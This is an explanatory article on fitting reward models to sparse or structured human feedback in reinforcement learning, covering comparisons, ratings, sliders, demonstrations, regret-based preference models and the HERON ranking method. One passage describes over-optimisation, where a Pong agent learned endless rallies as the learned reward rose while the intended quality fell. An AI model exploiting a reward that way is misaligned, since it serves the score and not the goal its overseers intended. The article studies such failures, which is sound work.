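# Reward modelling from structured or sparse human feedback in reinforcement learning

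## Reward models and the two ways feedback is sparse

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. In a board game, the rules determine the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down, so a developer has to build it from human feedback, such as a judgement of which of two attempts is better, a list of what matters most, or an occasional confirmation that the task is done. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that the developer fits to this feedback and then uses to score the agent's behaviour during training.

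### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

For example, a language model might read a problem statement and write a program, which a computer then runs against a set of tests. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Here it is the network that picks the next token (a word or part of one), given the problem and everything written so far. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, which for a language model is the prompt and its response. A segment is a continuous piece of a trajectory.

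In the notation of Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward function gives a number to each action in each state, and the return of a trajectory τ is the discounted sum of those numbers:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting states and random outcomes. In the programming example, every token earns zero reward until the program is finished and the tests run. With γ set to 1, the return is therefore the score of the finished program, which is why people who train language models usually speak of a response's reward rather than its return.

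In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model at NVIDIA on 24,000 coding problems using three feedback signals. The first was the share of tests passed, from 0 to 1. The second, a length reward, was 1 if the response stayed within a target length and the program passed every test. The third, a bug reward, was 1 if the program ran without a compilation or runtime error. Training requires a single score, so the three signals have to be combined.

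### Why the weights are hard to set

Designers usually combine the signals in a weighted sum, r = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, where each z is a signal and each w is a weight they pick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes one for traffic lights. It adds the number of vehicles that get through, then subtracts the number of light changes, 0.25 times the number of emergency stops, and 0.5 times each of queue length, waiting time and delay. An emergency stop therefore counts half as much as a unit of queue length, a ratio that no fact about traffic determines.

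The most obvious problem with adding rewards is that their scales can differ. Suppose one program passes half its tests in 900 tokens and another passes all of them in 1,100. A reward that subtracts the token count from the share of tests passed, with a weight of 1 on each, gives −899.5 to the first and −1,099 to the second, so the program that fails half its tests gets the higher reward. Real cases are less extreme. In a tool-calling task, where the model has to call outside software correctly, Liu and colleagues used a format reward of 0 or 1 alongside a correctness reward from −3 to 3. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's own certainty, and reports that the certainty reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten when the two were simply added. The common remedy is to normalise each signal separately, by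 subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding them.

Normalising signals does not remove the correlation between them. A program that crashes on launch passes no tests, so the bug signal and the test signal are correlated. Suppose both are normalised, their correlation is 0.8, and the designer gives tests a weight of 1 and bug-free running a weight of 0.3. By the formula in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), the covariance of the total with the test signal is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, and its covariance with the bug signal is 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1. The total follows the two signals almost equally, although the designer gave bug-free running less than a third of the weight of tests.

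On a tool-calling task, Olaleye and colleagues estimated that such cross terms made up 34% of the variance of the normalised sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four. These rewards were unusually dependent on each other because the setup zeroed the lesser ones whenever accuracy was not positive. Whether this is a distortion is also debatable, since Olaleye and colleagues point out that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant for the raw rewards. Their correction raised the training reward with three and four signals but did not improve accuracy on held-out problems. In a mathematics task with two nearly identical rewards, it lowered the one with the smaller weight, for correct format, from 0.67 to 0.13. Scale and correlation can also compound each other, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes correlated large-scale rewards suppressing the signal from small ones.

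So a designer cannot set the weights one at a time. Changing the weight on tests changes how much the bug signal matters, and each trial setting requires a training run. Changing a weight also doesn't reliably change the model's priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, and cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under either training method they compared. It rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learns to earn the length reward first at almost any weight.

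In practice, people guess at a reward, train a policy on it, look at the result and guess again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed published work on self-driving and found that all eight teams that described their process had tuned a linear reward by trial and error. Language models now do much of this guessing, which saves effort but doesn't give people a better way to state what they want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, a policy trains on it and the language model revises the code. According to the paper, rewards written this way typically far surpass hand-written ones. Most of them are still weighted sums, so weighted sums can clearly work, but later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients, with diminishing returns.

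### Learning the reward from comparisons

A person who cannot say how many tokens a passed test is worth can often still say which of two programs is better. The standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from such judgements:

1. Sample trajectories. The current policy attempts the task, for instance by writing several programs for each problem.
2. Collect comparisons. A person looks at two trajectories, or two segments, and labels one of them as preferred.
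3. Fit a reward model that gives the preferred member of each pair the higher score.
4. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.
5. Repeat, with trajectories from the improved policy.

Step 4 saves human time because the policy can make millions of attempts without a person watching any of them. Step 5 is needed because the policy changes, and early comparisons cover only the behaviour of an early policy. Without newer comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate to everything that comes later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried collecting all comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. This failure is related to over-optimisation, in which training raises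 the learned reward while the quality people wanted falls.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Step 3 needs a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and labels, which people supply. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B a logistic function of the difference between their summed rewards:

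P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person preferred A, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss over all the comparisons. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the reward gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option the person did not choose. That probability is 0.73 if the person chose B and 0.27 if they chose A, so the less expected choice produces a gradient nearly three times as large.

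The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as totals of 2 and 1, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and constant spread before training on it. Doubling the totals from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 also doubles the difference, which raises the probability to 0.88.

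The formula also assumes that people almost never err when the gap is large, but labellers misread clips or press the wrong key at some steady rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns 0.73 into 0.71 and caps every probability at 0.95. This adjustment matters most when a label is wrong. At a reward gap of 10, a wrong label produces a loss of 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, so it distorts the fit much less. Christiano and colleagues also recorded a tie as half a vote for each side, which draws the two rewards together.

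The loss measures how well the network predicts comparisons, but the policy needs a reward that is good to train on. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. A reward model can predict most labels correctly and still be wrong about the unusual trajectories that a policy finds when it searches for high scores.

### The 2017 experiments

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups working independently in 2011. The best-known paper came later, from Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. It applied deep learning, using neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, to much harder tasks than earlier work had. People compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

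On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. The agent matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert with human labels. The more telling demonstrations were of behaviours that had no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, a two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from 800, and a driving agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. These results call for some caution because the robotics curves for real human feedback each come from a single run and the authors labelled the novel behaviours themselves.

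Christiano and colleagues put the labelled share of the agent's experience at less than 1% in their preprint and about 0.1% in the conference abstract. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. These figures are now dated, and they came from tasks where people could judge a clip at a glance.

Language model developers adopted the method. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) credits InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, with the pipeline that is now standard: fine-tune on examples, fit a reward model to ranked outputs, then optimise the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers two alternatives that have since become common. One-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation train the policy on the comparisons without a separate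 reward model, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as a test suite.

### Sparse rewards and small label budgets

People call feedback sparse in two unrelated situations. The first is a sparse reward, which is zero for almost all behaviour. The standard example is rewarding a program only if it passes every test, because nearly all of a beginner's programs score zero and a near miss scores the same as gibberish. The second is a small label budget, which limits people to a few judgements. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the usual reasons: human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent.

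Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. Tests run automatically, so a developer can check a million programs and still find that hardly any earn a reward. The backflip reward model was fitted to only 900 labels, but it returned a graded score at every step, so the agent always had a signal to learn from. A surgical robot whose rare successes only a surgeon can confirm would have both problems.

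A sparse reward requires extra signals that tell one failure from another, while a small label budget requires better questions and more use of each answer. Comparisons alone do not solve the problem of sparse reward, because two failing programs tie if the only criterion is passing every test. Christiano and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they simulated a labeller from the true scores of Atari games, where both clips fairly often had zero reward.

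How sparse a reward is also depends on the policy, since a reward that a weak policy rarely earns can be frequent for a strong one. In the 2024 experiments of Bukharin and colleagues, a model trained only on example solutions solved 1.59% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on a single try. Many current training methods sample a group of attempts at one problem and learn from the differences among them. If every attempt had that same 1.59% chance, a group of 16 would contain no success 77% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from it. Real successes cluster on easy problems, so groups with no success would be even more common on hard ones. The model that Liu and colleagues started from already passed 28% of the individual tests on APPS problems, and it passed about 68% after training, though this is a more lenient measure than solving the whole problem.

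### Three kinds of structure

Feedback can also carry structure, meaning some known relation among its parts that a reward can exploit.

Ranked criteria are several measurements of the same trajectory, listed in order of importance. For the program writer, the order might be tests passed, then freedom from crashes, then brevity. The person ranks the criteria but doesn't assign them weights. HERON (Bukharin et al.) automatically turns this ranking into comparisons.

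Stages divide the trajectory in time. An agent that repairs software might first find the faulty file, then reproduce the failure, then write the fix. A judgement about one stage applies only to that segment. Stages are ordered by when they happen, so an early stage may matter no more than a late one. RDA, one of the systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, breaks a robot's task into subtasks and collects feedback on each.

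Feedback can combine an overall verdict with verdicts on parts, as when a code reviewer grades a program as a whole and also scores its correctness, readability and speed. The overall score is a holistic reward, and the list of separately scored criteria is a rubric. The criteria don't need to be ranked. The overall score can reflect qualities that no criterion covers, and it can conflict with all the individual scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses this structure for image generators, with a general preference reward alongside rubric rewards.

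Compiling, running and passing the tests can be either ranked criteria or stages, depending on when someone measures them. If the model produces one finished program, all three are measurements of the same object, so they are ranked criteria. They are stages if an agent writes, compiles and repairs the program in successive steps and receives a judgement after each.

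## Choosing what to ask people for

A developer can ask people to compare two attempts, rank several, rate them one at a time, do the task themselves, correct a robot as it moves, or explain what they liked. To learn from any of these answers, the developer needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable each answer would be if a given reward were the true one. The developer then fits the reward model by searching for the reward that makes people's actual answers most probable.

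### Comparisons and rankings

A comparison is quick to give, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer. Many versions multiply the difference between the two trajectories' returns by a number β that describes how reliable the person is. If the returns differ by 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer the trajectory with the higher return 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The main drawback of comparisons is that they are only relative. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone who sees two bad attempts can at best call them equal, and cannot report that both are bad.

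In a ranking, the person puts several trajectories in order. The usual likelihood, the Plackett-Luce model, assumes that the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of the rest, and so on, and that each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's return. For three trajectories with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With only two trajectories, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

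Splitting a ranking into pairs allows reuse of Bradley-Terry code, but the pairs are not independent labels. Ranking four trajectories gives six pairs, some of which follow from others, since A over B and B over C imply A over C. Treating all six as independent overstates the evidence, and one misplaced trajectory can make three of them wrong.

### Ratings

For a rating, the person watches one trajectory and picks a level such as bad, neutral or good. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a standard likelihood from statistics, the ordered logit model. It assumes that the person forms a noisy impression of the return, and that a set of cutpoints divides these impressions into levels:

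P(level k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

Here F is the logistic function, R is the return and the ψs are the cutpoints. If the cutpoints are 0 and 2 and the return is 1, the probabilities are 0.27 for bad, 0.46 for neutral and 0.27 for good. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from bad to neutral can be a different size from the step from neutral to good.

People use rating scales differently, and the same person's standards can shift as the agent improves. RbRL, an earlier method, handles this badly because it needs fixed boundaries between rating levels, and its loss pulls the predicted returns of all trajectories with the same rating towards the midpoint of that level, even if some are clearly better than others.

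R4, the method that Kharyal and colleagues propose, uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step it does the following:

1. Draw one trajectory from each rating level.
2. Predict the return of each with the reward model.
3. Rank the predictions, using a smooth approximation of ranking so that gradients can pass through it.
4. Take the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings as the loss.

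Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model's predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and it falls to zero once the model swaps the ranks of the first and third.

R4 comes with a proof that, if people rate without error, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that put every pair of differently rated trajectories in the right order. The loss uses only the order of the ratings, so it gives up one of their advantages, which is that "bad" means bad in absolute terms. If every trajectory so far has the same rating, there is nothing to learn from. R4's simulated experiments partly avoid this problem by using finer rating levels early in training, when most attempts are poor, and merging them later.

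In simulation, Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three comparison-based methods on six robot tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. The feedback budget counted a rating and a comparison equally, which if anything favours the comparison-based methods, because a person has to watch two trajectories to compare them.

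In another study of R4, eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Participants chose their own number of levels, from 4 to 12, and some used a level for just one trajectory. R4 would then include that trajectory in every training step, so a mistaken rating could do a lot of damage. Even so, R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than RbRL on both tasks, and did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Participants rated the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study is good evidence that R4 beats RbRL, but no participants gave comparisons, so it doesn't show that people should switch from comparisons to ratings.

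### Scores at the end of an episode

Sometimes a person can only judge the finished attempt, or episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) studies scores from 0 to K − 1, given once per episode. In its model, the probability of score i is proportional to exp(wᵢ · φ), where φ is a feature vector describing the trajectory and wᵢ is the weight vector for that score. The reward is the expected score. If the probabilities of scores 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the reward is 2.0.

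Unlike the ordered logit model, this formula treats the levels as separate, unordered categories. That makes it more flexible, but it has to estimate K weight vectors instead of one reward and a few cutpoints. A score for the whole episode can also reward things that no single step reveals, such as collecting every coin before reaching the exit, but a low score doesn't show which step went wrong.

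The algorithm fits the weights to all scores so far and increases the estimated reward by a bonus that shrinks as episodes accumulate. It then trains a policy on this optimistic reward, runs the policy for another episode and collects a new score. Elahi and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

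The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the environment and because it contains a factor of e⁸ᴮ, where B limits the size of the weights. At B = 1 that factor is already about 3,000, even though with four levels no score could then be more than 1.65 times as likely as another. The experiments replaced the theoretical bonus with a much simpler one, 10/√n after n episodes. The agent learned to collect three coins and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid over 6,000 episodes, and random scores slowed it down. All the scores were simulated, and few people would be willing to score 6,000 episodes.

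### Degree of preference

A slider lets the person show how much better one trajectory is than another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used a slider from −1 to 1, with 0 for no preference. In their likelihood, they model the slider position as proportional to the difference in return, until the difference is large enough that the person pushes the slider all the way to one end. They then add Gaussian noise and round to the nearest mark.

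When a person chooses between two trajectories, the choice rules out reward functions that rank them the other way. A slider lets the person also show how strongly they prefer one. If the answer is noiseless and falls short of either end of the slider, it fixes the difference in reward between the two trajectories, relative to the largest difference the person can imagine for the task. In a driving simulation with ten features, where the system chose informative questions, the cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights after 20 questions was 0.86 with a slider and 0.77 with a choice that allowed ties. With random questions, it was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the choice.

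The results with people were less clear. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, a robot served drinks, and each person answered ten questions per method. Rewards learned from the slider predicted later slider answers better than rewards learned from choices. But participants did not significantly prefer the resulting robot behaviour, found choices slightly easier, and didn't find the slider more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show a difference between the methods, which is plausible, since the simulated behaviour was already close to optimal with choices alone.

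### Demonstrations, corrections and stops

In a demonstration, the person does the task. The usual likelihood assumes that the demonstrator favours actions with a high Q-value, which is the best expected return available after taking that action. The probability of action a in state s is

exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b, and the likelihood of the demonstration is the product over its steps. With only two actions available, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q-values in place of returns. The Q-values depend on the reward, so an exact calculation has to solve the task again for every candidate reward. Demonstrations also require skill, and they cover only the states that the demonstrator visits.

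A person gives a correction by changing what the robot is already doing, for example by pushing its arm away from a laptop. The simplest likelihood treats the corrected trajectory as preferred to the original. A fuller likelihood treats the corrected trajectory as a choice among all those the person could have produced by pushing. The two can lead to different rewards. If someone moves the arm 5 cm, both imply that the new position is better than the old one, but only the fuller likelihood implies that 5 cm is better than 20 cm. That inference would be wrong if the person stopped because pushing was tiring.

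A stop is a cruder intervention because it shows that the agent has gone wrong somewhere, but not what it should have done instead. Baur and colleagues set the chance of a stop at each step to 1 − exp(−λD). Here D is the value lost to poor actions so far, with older mistakes discounted, and λ measures how strict the supervisor is. With λ = 0.1 and D = 5, the chance is 39%.

### Verbal reasons

A comparison doesn't show why the person preferred one clip, so a reward model can easily learn the wrong difference. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) asked people to type their reason after each comparison. The language model GPT-4 was given the text and a short list of features, such as speed and distance to people. It returned the relevant features, whether the person approved of each, and whether its value was high or low. A program then found the part of the preferred clip where each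 of those features was highest or lowest, and training raised or lowered the reward there.

PREDILECT adds terms for the text to the Bradley-Terry loss instead of defining a likelihood for it. The developer sets the weights of these terms by hand. The choice of weights matters because the terms are linear in the reward, so they keep pushing it in the same direction however large it already is.

Forty people recruited online compared clips of a robot moving through a corridor, and half of them could also explain their preferences in text. With 400 comparisons in each group, the policy trained with text reached a reward of just over 0.8, against about 0.6 without it. People who had a preference gave a reason 61% of the time. The weak point was GPT-4's interpretation of the text. Judged against a human labeller, it identified features with 86% accuracy and the person's approval or disapproval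 with 77%, and about 12% of the features it reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the error rates would probably be lower now, but some of the difficulty comes from ambiguity in the text itself. Holk and colleagues give two examples in which people liked a slower pace, and GPT-4 returned low speed as good in one and high speed as bad in the other. Both readings are reasonable, but they change the reward at different moments of the clip.

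### How much an answer can tell

We can use information theory to compare these forms of feedback. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, and with n equally likely answers it carries log₂ n bits. No method can learn more than this from the answer.

| What the person gives | Possible answers | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 |
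| Comparison allowing ties | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five-level rating | 5 | 2.3 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 |
| Ranking of four trajectories | 24 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of six criteria | 720 | 9.5 |

The effort also differs. Per trajectory watched, a comparison carries at most 0.5 bits, a ranking of four about 1.1 and a five-level rating 2.3. The person ranks the criteria only once, without watching any trajectories, and the developer can apply that ranking to every trajectory. However, its 9.5 bits describe the person's priorities, so they don't help if the criteria leave out something important.

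Real answers carry less information than these ceilings because people make mistakes. A comparison that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits, and one that is right 73% of the time carries 0.16. A five-level rating that is right 60% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other levels, carries 0.55 bits, about the same as the 90% comparison. The ceiling is also lower when raters use the scale unevenly. If 80% of trajectories get the same rating and the rest are split evenly among the other four levels, even a perfect rater conveys only 1.1 bits per answer.

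Noise removes the most information from slider feedback. Wilde and colleagues used pilot trials to set the noise in their user studies to a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the noiseless positions are spread evenly along the slider, that much noise leaves at most 0.95 of the 4.4 bits. A plain choice by the same person would carry about 0.55 bits, so the slider still conveys more, but less than twice as much.

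### Combining different types of feedback

The likelihoods above look different, but most of them share a structure that Jeon, Milli and Dragan described in 2020 as reward-rational choice. The person chooses an option c from a set C, and better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

R(c) is the return of the trajectory that option c stands for, or the average return if it stands for several. The sum runs over every option c′ in C. In a comparison, C contains two trajectories. In a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done, and in a correction, every movement they could have changed the robot's movement to. With an off switch, the options are to let the robot continue or to have it stay where it is.

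To use the formula, the developer has to assume which options the person was choosing from, and often nobody knows. A lot can depend on that assumption, as the 5 cm push shows. But the formula also provides a principled way to combine different kinds of feedback. If the answers are independent once the reward is fixed, their likelihoods multiply, so a demonstration and a comparison can both count as evidence about the same reward.

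MAVRL applies this idea with neural networks. One network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. The training procedure samples rewards from this distribution and scores them by how likely they make each type of feedback (comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops). A second network estimates the Q-values needed to evaluate demonstrations and stops, and an extra loss term keeps them consistent with the rewards. This avoids solving the task again for every candidate reward. On small grid tasks, training took about a thirtieth of the time of a standard method for the same kind of inference, with comparable or better results.

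MAVRL only partly removes the need to decide how much each type of feedback should count, contrary to what Baur and colleagues argue. The developer still has to set or estimate β and λ, and a higher β gives each wrongly predicted comparison more influence on the reward. The printed objective also averages over the answers within each type, whereas multiplying likelihoods would mean summing their logarithms. Averaging would give a type with 256 answers no more total weight than a type with four.

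In the experiments, different types of feedback complemented each other. On the grids, demonstrations gave confident reward estimates along the demonstrated path but little information elsewhere. Ratings identified the goal but not much around it, and stops showed which areas to avoid. Using all four types gave the best or nearly the best policy on four of six tasks. One exception was a simulated lunar lander, where demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and no combination did better. On this scale, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

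Combining feedback types usually meant using more feedback, so Baur and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total amount held equal. The combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative type often worked better.

MAVRL was also tested with wrong assumptions about the person, for example when a labeller was noisier than assumed. On two grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its score when the wrong assumption was about comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was about demonstrations. This is a serious weakness, because demonstrations were the most useful single type of feedback on several tasks. All the feedback was simulated, so it isn't clear how well MAVRL would work with people whose errors follow a pattern.

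### Does a comparison reveal reward or regret?

The standard use of Bradley-Terry assumes that people compare the rewards collected within each clip, a quantity called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people actually judge how good the decisions were. They propose replacing the partial return with regret, the value lost by not acting optimally. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

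V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the best return available from a state.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and starts 4 steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first clip ends 2 steps from the goal, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends 6 steps away, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

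Knox and colleagues also prove a result about identifiability, which means being able to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, given unlimited comparisons that follow the model. Regret has this property. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips reveal the optimal actions. Partial return lacks the property in three situations:

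- **Comparisons contain no errors.** Take a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The order of the outcomes is always win, safe, lose. But the gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 and not if it is 9. Errors help here, because how often people choose the worse option reveals how large the gap is.
- **Episodes can vary in length.** Adding 2 to every step turns a penalty of 1 into a bonus of 1, so the agent should now avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same.
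- **Clips are one step long.** The discount factor then has no effect on comparisons, so they can't reveal it.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss in predicting these comparisons was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret was therefore modestly better, giving people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 57% instead of 54%. When data was scarce, policies learned with regret were near-optimal more often. With more comparisons, both models produced near-optimal policies, although Knox and colleagues had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial-return model.

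The regret model also makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful on tasks they don't know well, although the participants in this study had been trained on the game. It also assumes that people judge a decision by its expected result, so they would rate buying a lottery ticket as a bad decision even if the ticket won. Calculating regret requires the best possible return under every candidate reward, which Knox and colleagues approximated using a set of policies prepared in advance.

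For language models, the choice between the partial-return and regret models of preference often makes no difference. The two predict the same preferences when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and chance plays no part in how actions change the state. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions. The choice matters most for short clips of robots and games, where much of the value lies in what happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they judge. A developer who fits partial returns should therefore ask people to judge only what happens in the clip, and one who fits regret should ask which clip shows the better decisions.

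## Turning a ranking of criteria into comparisons

Comparisons spare people from choosing weights, but somebody has to watch and judge every pair. If a developer can already measure what matters, such as tests passed or cars waiting, a computer can judge the pairs once a person has specified which measurements matter more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method, called HERON. A person ranks the feedback signals once, a fixed rule uses the ranking to label pairs of trajectories, and a reward model learns from the labels as if a person had supplied them. Bukharin and colleagues published a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

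### The algorithm

The person lists the signals from most to least important. Higher values have to mean better behaviour on every signal, so a queue length gets a minus sign. HERON then works as follows:

1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories. The first policy can come from imitating expert examples, from training on a hand-written reward, or from random initialisation.
2. Set a margin for each signal. By default this is the signal's standard deviation over the collected trajectories.
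3. Compare two trajectories on the most important signal. If their values differ by more than the margin, the trajectory with the higher value wins. Otherwise they tie on that signal, and the comparison moves to the next one down.
4. Discard the pair if it ties on every signal.
5. Fit a reward model to the remaining labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. Train the policy on the learned reward, and go back to step 1 if the first policy was poor.

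Returning to step 1 matters most when training starts from random behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues observed that the reward model's accuracy dropped sharply when the trajectories started coming from a trained policy instead of a random one. In their code experiments, they started from a model that could already imitate expert solutions, and one round was enough.

Christiano and colleagues kept ties in their data, but HERON discards full ties because Bukharin and colleagues found that including them made almost no difference to training.

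HERON can also help when the reward is sparse. The developer ranks the sparse reward first, followed by surrogate signals that stand in for it where it gives no information. For example, if two programs both fail, they tie on the sparse reward, and a surrogate such as the type of error decides between them. HERON uses surrogates only to break ties, whereas reward shaping adds extra reward for them.

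### An example with three programs

Suppose a language model writes three programs for the same problem. Program A passes 60% of the tests but crashes on some inputs. Programs B and C never crash but give wrong answers; B passes 55% of the tests and C passes 10%. The criteria, in order of importance, are tests passed, type of error, and similarity to an expert's solution. The margin on tests passed is 20 percentage points, close to the standard deviation of these three scores (about 22).

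- **A and C** differ by 50 points on tests passed, so A wins.
- **B and C** differ by 45 points, so B wins.
- **A and B** differ by only 5 points, so they tie on tests passed. A wrong answer is a milder error than a crash, so B wins on type of error.

The resulting order is B, A, C. The hand-written reward from CodeRL, a 2022 system for training code models, would order them differently. As Bukharin and colleagues restate it, CodeRL gives −1 to a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for failing a test, and 1 for passing every test. B and C would both get −0.3, although B passes more than five times as many tests, and A would rank below C with −0.6.

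Labelling takes almost no extra effort once the signals are available. Twenty programs for one problem yield 190 pairs, which would be a lot of work for a person to label.

The rule uses the signals to label pairs, but the reward model takes only states and actions as input. In the code task, it therefore has to estimate a program's quality from its text. Starting from a network already trained on code helps, and Bukharin and colleagues count using such knowledge as one of HERON's advantages. But estimating quality from the text introduces errors that using the test results directly would avoid.

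The labels also don't record how much better one program is than another. If the reward model gives B, A and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the average loss over the three labels is 0.25. Doubling the rewards reduces the loss to 0.09, and tripling them reduces it further. If a person sometimes chose A over B, the labels would show that the two are close, but HERON's rule gives the same answer every time. The gaps between rewards then depend largely on how long the developer trains the reward model and how well the model can tell similar programs apart. A win on tests passed also counts as much as a win on similarity to an expert's solution. Bukharin and colleagues suggest treating wins on more important signals as stronger preferences, but leave this for future work.

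### What the margins do

The margins determine how often the lower-ranked signals affect the comparison. With margins of zero, the order is lexicographic, meaning a lower-ranked signal counts only when two trajectories have identical values on every higher-ranked one. If the top signal is finely measured, such ties are rare and the lower signals hardly matter.

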